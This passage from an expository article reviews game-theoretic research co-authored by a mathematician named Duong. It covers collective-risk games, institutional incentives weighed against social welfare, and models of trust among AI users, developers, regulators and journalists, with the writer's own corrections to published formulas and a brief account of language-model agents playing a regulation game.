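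The same paper covers the collective-risk game, a common model of climate action. Each member of a group of $n$ has an endowment $B$, and a cooperator contributes a fraction $c$ of it. If fewer than $m$ members contribute, everyone loses whatever they have left with probability $r$. One person's contribution changes the outcome only when exactly $m-1$ others contribute. Averaged over all mixed states, a cooperator's advantage is

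$$-cB+rB\,\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}.$$

The required number of contributors, $m$, drops out of the average, so it affects the total cost but not the minimum incentive. Suppose 101 people play in groups of six, each with an endowment of 10 and the option to contribute 1. At $\beta=0.1$, 90 per cent cooperation requires an incentive of 0.74 if the risk of disaster is 30 per cent. If the risk is 90 per cent, no incentive is needed because fear of the loss already motivates enough people to contribute.

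### Cooperation against social welfare

In all these calculations, cooperation is the goal and money is the constraint. In a 2024 article listed on Duong's page *Research interests*, Han, Duong and the physicist Matjaž Perc argued that mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation versus social welfare*, extend the argument to reciprocity, optional participation and other ways of sustaining cooperation, and conclude that welfare should be the primary objective. Each of these mechanisms can impose costs on individuals or institutions, and past some point the costs may outweigh the benefits of more cooperation.

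Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, work out the consequences for the donation game, with Duong and Han among the co-authors. Here $\theta$ is what the institution spends on each cooperator and $a\theta$ is what the cooperator receives. Each cooperator then adds

$$b-c-(1-a)\theta$$

to social welfare per round. One of their cases has 100 players, $b=2$, $c=1$ and $a=0.8$, so a fifth of the money is lost on the way. At $\beta=10$, spending 1.3 per cooperator already makes cooperation practically permanent, and each cooperator adds 0.74. Spending 5 increases cooperation by less than one part in a hundred million, and the losses eat up the entire gain. Above 5, every cooperator lowers welfare.

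The group proves that the best reward, where one exists, is either zero or close to $(c+b/(N-1))/a$, which is 1.28 in this case. It is zero under weak selection and jumps towards 1.28 at a critical selection strength. If $a$ is greater than 1, each unit spent produces more than one unit of payoff, and welfare keeps growing with the reward, so there is no best reward unless the budget is limited.

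Considering welfare also changes how reward and punishment compare. A fine costs the institution money and lowers the defector's payoff, whereas most of a reward may reach its recipient. Nguyen and colleagues find that in a population of 100, if the two are equally efficient, reward produces more welfare than punishment of equal strength as long as at least about 9 per cent of the money reaches the recipient.

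However, they add up welfare only over the rounds in which both strategies are present, as in the cost formula. This is a problem because the total leaves out what people earn after a contest ends, and it also rises when the contest merely takes longer. In the example with 101 players and $\beta=0.1$, now with $a=0.8$, this measure makes a reward of zero the best choice, even though without a reward that population almost always defects and earns next to nothing.

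When mutation is rare, the long-run average seems a better measure. If the institution keeps paying when everyone cooperates, welfare per person per round is close to $\omega\,[b-c-(1-a)\theta]$. In the example, welfare peaks at 0.64, with a reward of about 1.68 and cooperation 96 per cent of the time. Raising cooperation to 99.9 per cent requires a reward of 2.14 and lowers welfare to 0.57. So maximizing cooperation still doesn't maximize welfare, but the best reward is far from zero.

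The long-run average also weakens the case for reward. With equal efficiency $a$, punishment gives more welfare than an equally strong reward when cooperation occurs more than $(1+a)/2$ of the time, or 90 per cent when $a=0.8$. At 99 per cent cooperation, punishment yields 0.96 per person per round and reward only 0.62, because the institution has few defectors to fine but must reward every cooperator in every round.

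## A game between AI users, developers and regulators

The models in the previous section assume that the institution handing out rewards and fines always does its job. Alalawi, Bova and nine colleagues, including Duong and Han, drop this assumption in *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024). They treat regulators as players with their own costs and incomes, like the private audit firms to which a government might delegate the work. They then ask when developers will build safe AI and when users will adopt it.

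### Why regulators stop enforcing

Each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator. The user either trusts an AI system and adopts it or does without. The developer complies with the safety rules, at an extra cost of $c_P$, or violates them. The regulator enforces the rules, at a cost of $c_R$, or saves the money. If the user adopts, the payoffs are:

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
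|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | $b_U$ | $b_P-c_P$ | $b_R-c_R$ |
| Complies | Does not enforce | $b_U$ | $b_P-c_P$ | $b_R$ |
| Violates | Enforces | $\varepsilon b_U$ | $b_P-u$ | $b_R-c_R-v$ |
| Violates | Does not enforce | $\varepsilon b_U$ | $b_P$ | $b_R$ |

A safe system is worth $b_U$ to the user and an unsafe one $\varepsilon b_U$, where $\varepsilon$ is at most 1 and is negative if unsafe AI does harm. The developer earns $b_P$ from the sale and pays a fine $u$ if an enforcing regulator catches it breaking the rules. The regulator's funding, $b_R$, depends on adoption, and punishing a violator costs it $v$. If the user doesn't adopt the system, nobody earns anything, but a compliant developer still pays $c_P$ and an enforcing regulator still pays $c_R$.

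Let $x$ be the share of users who trust, $y$ the share of developers who comply and $z$ the share of regulators who enforce. Averaging over all encounters gives the advantage of each of these strategies over its alternative:

$$\text{trust: } b_U\,[y+\varepsilon(1-y)],\qquad \text{comply: } uxz-c_P,\qquad \text{enforce: } -c_R-x(1-y)v.$$

Enforcing the rules leaves a regulator worse off whatever the other players do. It adds to the regulator's costs but never to its income, because users cannot tell a strict regulator from a lax one. The share of regulators that enforce, $z$, therefore shrinks towards zero.

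The fine $u$ does not appear in that expression, so raising it cannot keep regulators enforcing the rules. If all users adopt AI and $c_P=0.5$, a fine of 1.5 deters violations as long as at least a third of regulators enforce. With a fine of 150, one regulator in 300 is enough, but the share who enforce eventually falls below that too, and developers stop complying. Users then adopt unsafe AI if it still benefits them ($\varepsilon>0$) and refuse it if it harms them.

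### Rewards for catching violators

Suppose a government pays regulators $b_{fo}$ for each violator they catch. The advantage of enforcing becomes

$$-c_R+x(1-y)(b_{fo}-v).$$

The paper's simulations use $c_P=c_R=0.5$, $u=1.5$ and $b_{fo}-v=1.5$. With these values, if all users trust, complying breaks even when $1.5z=0.5$, or $z=1/3$, and enforcing breaks even when $1.5(1-y)=0.5$, or $y=2/3$. The populations circle around the point $(y,z)=(2/3,1/3)$, like the taxpayers and inspectors in the earlier example.

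Over a full cycle, compliance averages exactly 2/3 and enforcement 1/3. A larger fine does not raise average compliance, and doubling it to 3 only halves the average share of regulators who enforce. A larger reward for regulators does raise average compliance, to 90 per cent if $b_{fo}-v=5$, but no reward makes compliance complete, because regulators whose reward depends on violations lose their reason to enforce once violations stop.

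While all users trust, the quantity $y^2(1-y)\,z(1-z)^2$ stays constant under the replicator equations, so each starting mix follows its own closed loop around a centre, and the size of the swings depends on where the populations start. The preprint calls this pattern a stable limit cycle, but that would mean that populations starting nearby end up on the same loop.

If unsafe AI does harm, a state without trust, compliance or enforcement is also stable, and populations that start with too little trust can end up there. The preprint lists another stable state for this case, in which all users trust and all developers comply although no regulator enforces. That state is unstable. A developer who breaks the rules there saves $c_P$ and risks no fine, so violations spread. The preprint also leaves $c_R$ out of its formula for an equilibrium in which all three populations are mixed. The share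 of enforcing regulators should be

$$z^*=\frac{c_P(b_{fo}-v)}{u\,c_R(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is twice the printed value when $c_R=0.5$. Neither slip changes the main result. In the journal version, published in *Applied Mathematics and Computation*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2025) again conclude that rewards bring about "some level" of safe development and trust if the technology is not too risky.

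### Conditional trust

The other remedy changes what users know. If regulators' records are public, users can adopt AI only when the regulator is known to enforce its rules. A lax regulator then loses its funding, and the three advantages become

$$\text{trust: } b_Uz\,[y+\varepsilon(1-y)],\qquad \text{comply: } uxz-c_P,$$

$$\text{enforce: } -c_R+b_Rx+(b_{fo}-v)x(1-y).$$

When everyone trusts, complies and enforces ($x=y=z=1$), the three payoff differences are $b_U$, $u-c_P$ and $b_R-c_R$. Small deviations in the three populations develop independently near this state, so the state is stable if all three differences are positive. The fine must exceed the cost of compliance, and the regulator's funding must exceed the cost of enforcement, but no reward is necessary. With $b_R=4$, the state is stable at $c_R=0.5$ and unstable at $c_R=5$.

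At the lower cost, the state of full trust, compliance and enforcement also persists despite random fluctuations. With $\beta=0.1$, $\varepsilon=-0.2$, $v=0.5$, rare mutation and no reward, three populations of 100 spend more than 99.9 per cent of the time in that state.

At the higher cost, conditional trust can leave users worse off than blind trust. If $\varepsilon>0$, users who trust blindly adopt unsafe AI and still benefit somewhat, whereas conditional users don't adopt it because no regulator enforces the rules.

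The result depends heavily on how regulators earn their money. A public agency with a fixed budget receives $b_R$ whether or not it enforces, so conditional trust gives it no reason to do so. The result also depends on users having only two choices, to trust conditionally or refuse. Suppose instead that a share $s$ of users trust conditionally and the rest adopt regardless. If developers comply, a regulator gains $b_Rs-c_R$ by enforcing, so enforcing is worthwhile only if $s$ exceeds $c_R/b_R$, which is one user in eight at the lower cost. But while all regulators enforce, users who adopt regardless do just as well as conditional ones, and better if looking up a regulator's record takes any effort. The share of conditional users could therefore drift below one in eight.

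### Journalists as a source of information

Someone has to tell users which regulators or developers deserve trust. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a fourth population, of journalists and other commentators. A commentator who investigates pays $c_I$ and always reports correctly, while one who does not is wrong with probability $p_w$. A correct report brings a reputational gain $b_I$ and a wrong one a loss $c_w$. If all users follow the commentary, investigating pays when

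$$p_w(b_I+c_w)>c_I.$$

With $p_w=0.5$ and $c_w=1$, any reputational gain is enough when an investigation costs 0.5. When it costs 5, the gain must exceed 9.

If commentators investigate developers, nobody buys an unsafe product. Developers then comply to protect their sales, and regulators stop enforcing without any harm to users. This state is stable as long as commentators gain from investigating and a sale is worth more to developers than the cost of compliance. If commentators investigate regulators instead, the outcome resembles conditional trust, and regulators have to enforce to keep their funding. Balabanova and colleagues (2026) published the study in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*.

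In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) leave out regulators and make users pay for good reporting. A user can adopt every product, adopt none, follow a careful outlet that judges developers correctly 90 per cent of the time, or follow a free one that guesses. In one setting, the user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and pays 0.05 to follow the careful outlet. Paying for the careful outlet is then the best choice only when about 30 to 88 per cent of developers build safe products. Users do better to adopt nothing below that range and everything above it.

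Developers in this setting earn 0.4 per sale and pay 0.2 for safety, so safety is worth the expense only if at least 62.5 per cent of users follow the careful outlet. When the outlet succeeds, it loses readers and unsafe products return. If the four user strategies start with equal shares, the populations go through such cycles when half of the developers are safe at first. When only 45 per cent are, the market collapses, with every product unsafe and no user adopting.

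With the cost of safety lowered and the cost of reporting raised slightly, to 0.1 each, the group tried about 1.17 million starting mixes of strategies, and 38.6 per cent ended in collapse. That figure may be wrong if the simulations used the replicator equations as printed, because the equation for each user strategy contains an extra factor of one minus that strategy's share. Separate simulations of finite populations also show cycles, and in these simulations random changes of strategy let cooperation recover even from a complete collapse.

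The two media papers reach different conclusions about whether good reporting can last because they give users different choices. In the four-population model, users can adopt AI only if they follow the commentary, so commentators never lose their audience by succeeding. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues allow blind adoption, which seems closer to how people use AI.

### Language models as players

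Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the four-way game. Four agents, all running on the same model (either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large), played a single round as user, developer, regulator and commentator. The prompt described the roles, labelled each agent's two choices only "Option A" and "Option B", and listed the payoffs for all 16 combinations. The agents could not communicate.

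Commentators investigated when the reputational gain was high enough, as the theory predicts, and regulators mostly did not enforce. When commentators investigated regulators, developers departed from the theory, apparently by cooperating less than it predicted. I would not read much into either result. An agent with the full payoff table in its prompt mainly has to work out which option has the higher payoff, and strategies cannot spread in a single round. Both models also date from 2024. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), again with Duong and Han among the authors, also studies language-model agents in regulation games.

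### Trust as a decision to check less

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) object that models of this kind treat trust as a single decision to adopt, although people trust more or less as they gain experience. Duong, Han and several of their 2024 co-authors also worked on this paper, so they are partly criticizing their own work. They instead define trust as checking less often. In their model, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds, and each check reduces the user's payoff. Some users always adopt, some never do, and some check every round and leave after a violation. Two other types reduce their checking to a quarter of the time, one after three safe rounds and the other after three unsafe ones.

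In the main example, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round from a user who adopts. An unsafe developer, after a fine of 0.1, earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but an average of 0.39 per round from one who checks and leaves after the first round. Safe developers therefore earn more than unsafe ones once about 11 per cent of users check, if all the others adopt without checking.

Keeping even that many is difficult. A blind adopter loses 0.8 per round on an unsafe product, and leaving after the first round reduces the average loss per round by 0.72. If a check costs 0.1, checking every round beats blind adoption once 14 per cent of developers are unsafe. If it costs 0.5, the threshold rises to 69 per cent, and if it costs 1, checking every round never beats blind adoption. The replicator equations, which include all five kinds of user, give similar results. When the cost of checking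 is low, developers become safe. At a cost of 0.5, the share of safe developers rises and falls in cycles, and at a cost of 1, developers end up producing unsafe AI that nobody adopts.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn by trial and error. When these agents chose at random a tenth of the time, 56 per cent of developers still built safe AI at a checking cost of 2, because experimenting kept several user strategies in use. When agents learned faster and experimented less, developers built unsafe AI and users did not adopt it at a checking cost of 1.5.

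If the fine exceeds the cost of safety, safe AI with universal blind adoption is stable. The model applies the fine automatically, so nobody pays for enforcement and regulators cannot shirk. This may explain why fines look more effective here than in the 2024 paper. A model with both costly checks and self-interested regulators would be a harder test of conditional trust, and the group proposes adding regulators as players.

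### Policy advice and limits

Alalawi and colleagues advise governments to build their own capacity to assess large AI systems, as Britain did with its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and to subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective. In the model, both would lower $c_R$. To make conditional trust possible, they want governments to tell users which regulators' methods are reliable. They also propose a register of AI models, so that users know which evaluation belongs to which system, and suggest that regulators publish their planned tests in advance.

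In later papers, Balabanova and colleagues call for transparency about developers and regulators as well as AI systems, because transparency makes investigations cheaper, and Bashir and colleagues recommend standard documentation, accessible audits, independent evaluations, and penalties that exceed the cost of compliance.

The 2024 paper also discusses monitoring large training runs, controlling computing hardware and coordinating between countries. The model does not include hardware or countries, so it does not support these proposals, though they may still be good ideas.

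Its authors acknowledge that each player has very few strategies. Users cannot choose between rival AI systems, and companies cannot move to a country with laxer rules. The model also leaves out most of the race between AI companies, which the authors expect to push even safety-minded companies to move faster. They call for tests against real-world evidence, but none of the papers estimates its payoffs from data. A government could use the condition $b_R>c_R$ to decide what to measure, but nobody has yet made those measurements for an actual AI regulator.

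### Duong's part in the work

The 2024 preprint lists its authors in roughly alphabetical order, without their individual contributions. Its analysis of equilibria is close to Duong's earlier research, so he may well have worked on that analysis, but this is a guess. *Trust or Check?* and *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* both mark some authors as equal first or equal last, but not Duong.

The University of Birmingham's record of the journal article, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2025), links it to Duong's EPSRC project on games under uncertainty and to his grant for simplifying models of finite populations. The EPSRC grant also supported Nataliya Balabanova, his Birmingham colleague and first author on the four-population study.

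The 2024 preprint and the four-population study both came out of a workshop called "AI Governance Modelling". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, funded the workshop through a grant to Han. Teesside University lists Duong as a participant in the 2026 workshop of the same name, held from 23 to 25 March.

In May 2026 the University of Birmingham held a workshop on game theory and AI. Chu Ziyue's invitation (2026), *Workshop: Game Theory in the Era of AI*, describes three days of talks and planning for joint funding proposals. It does not state a position on regulation or mention Duong, although his engagements for 2026 include the workshop and an October seminar series at Lancaster University on mathematics for AI. Duong does not appear to have published his own views on how governments should regulate AI.
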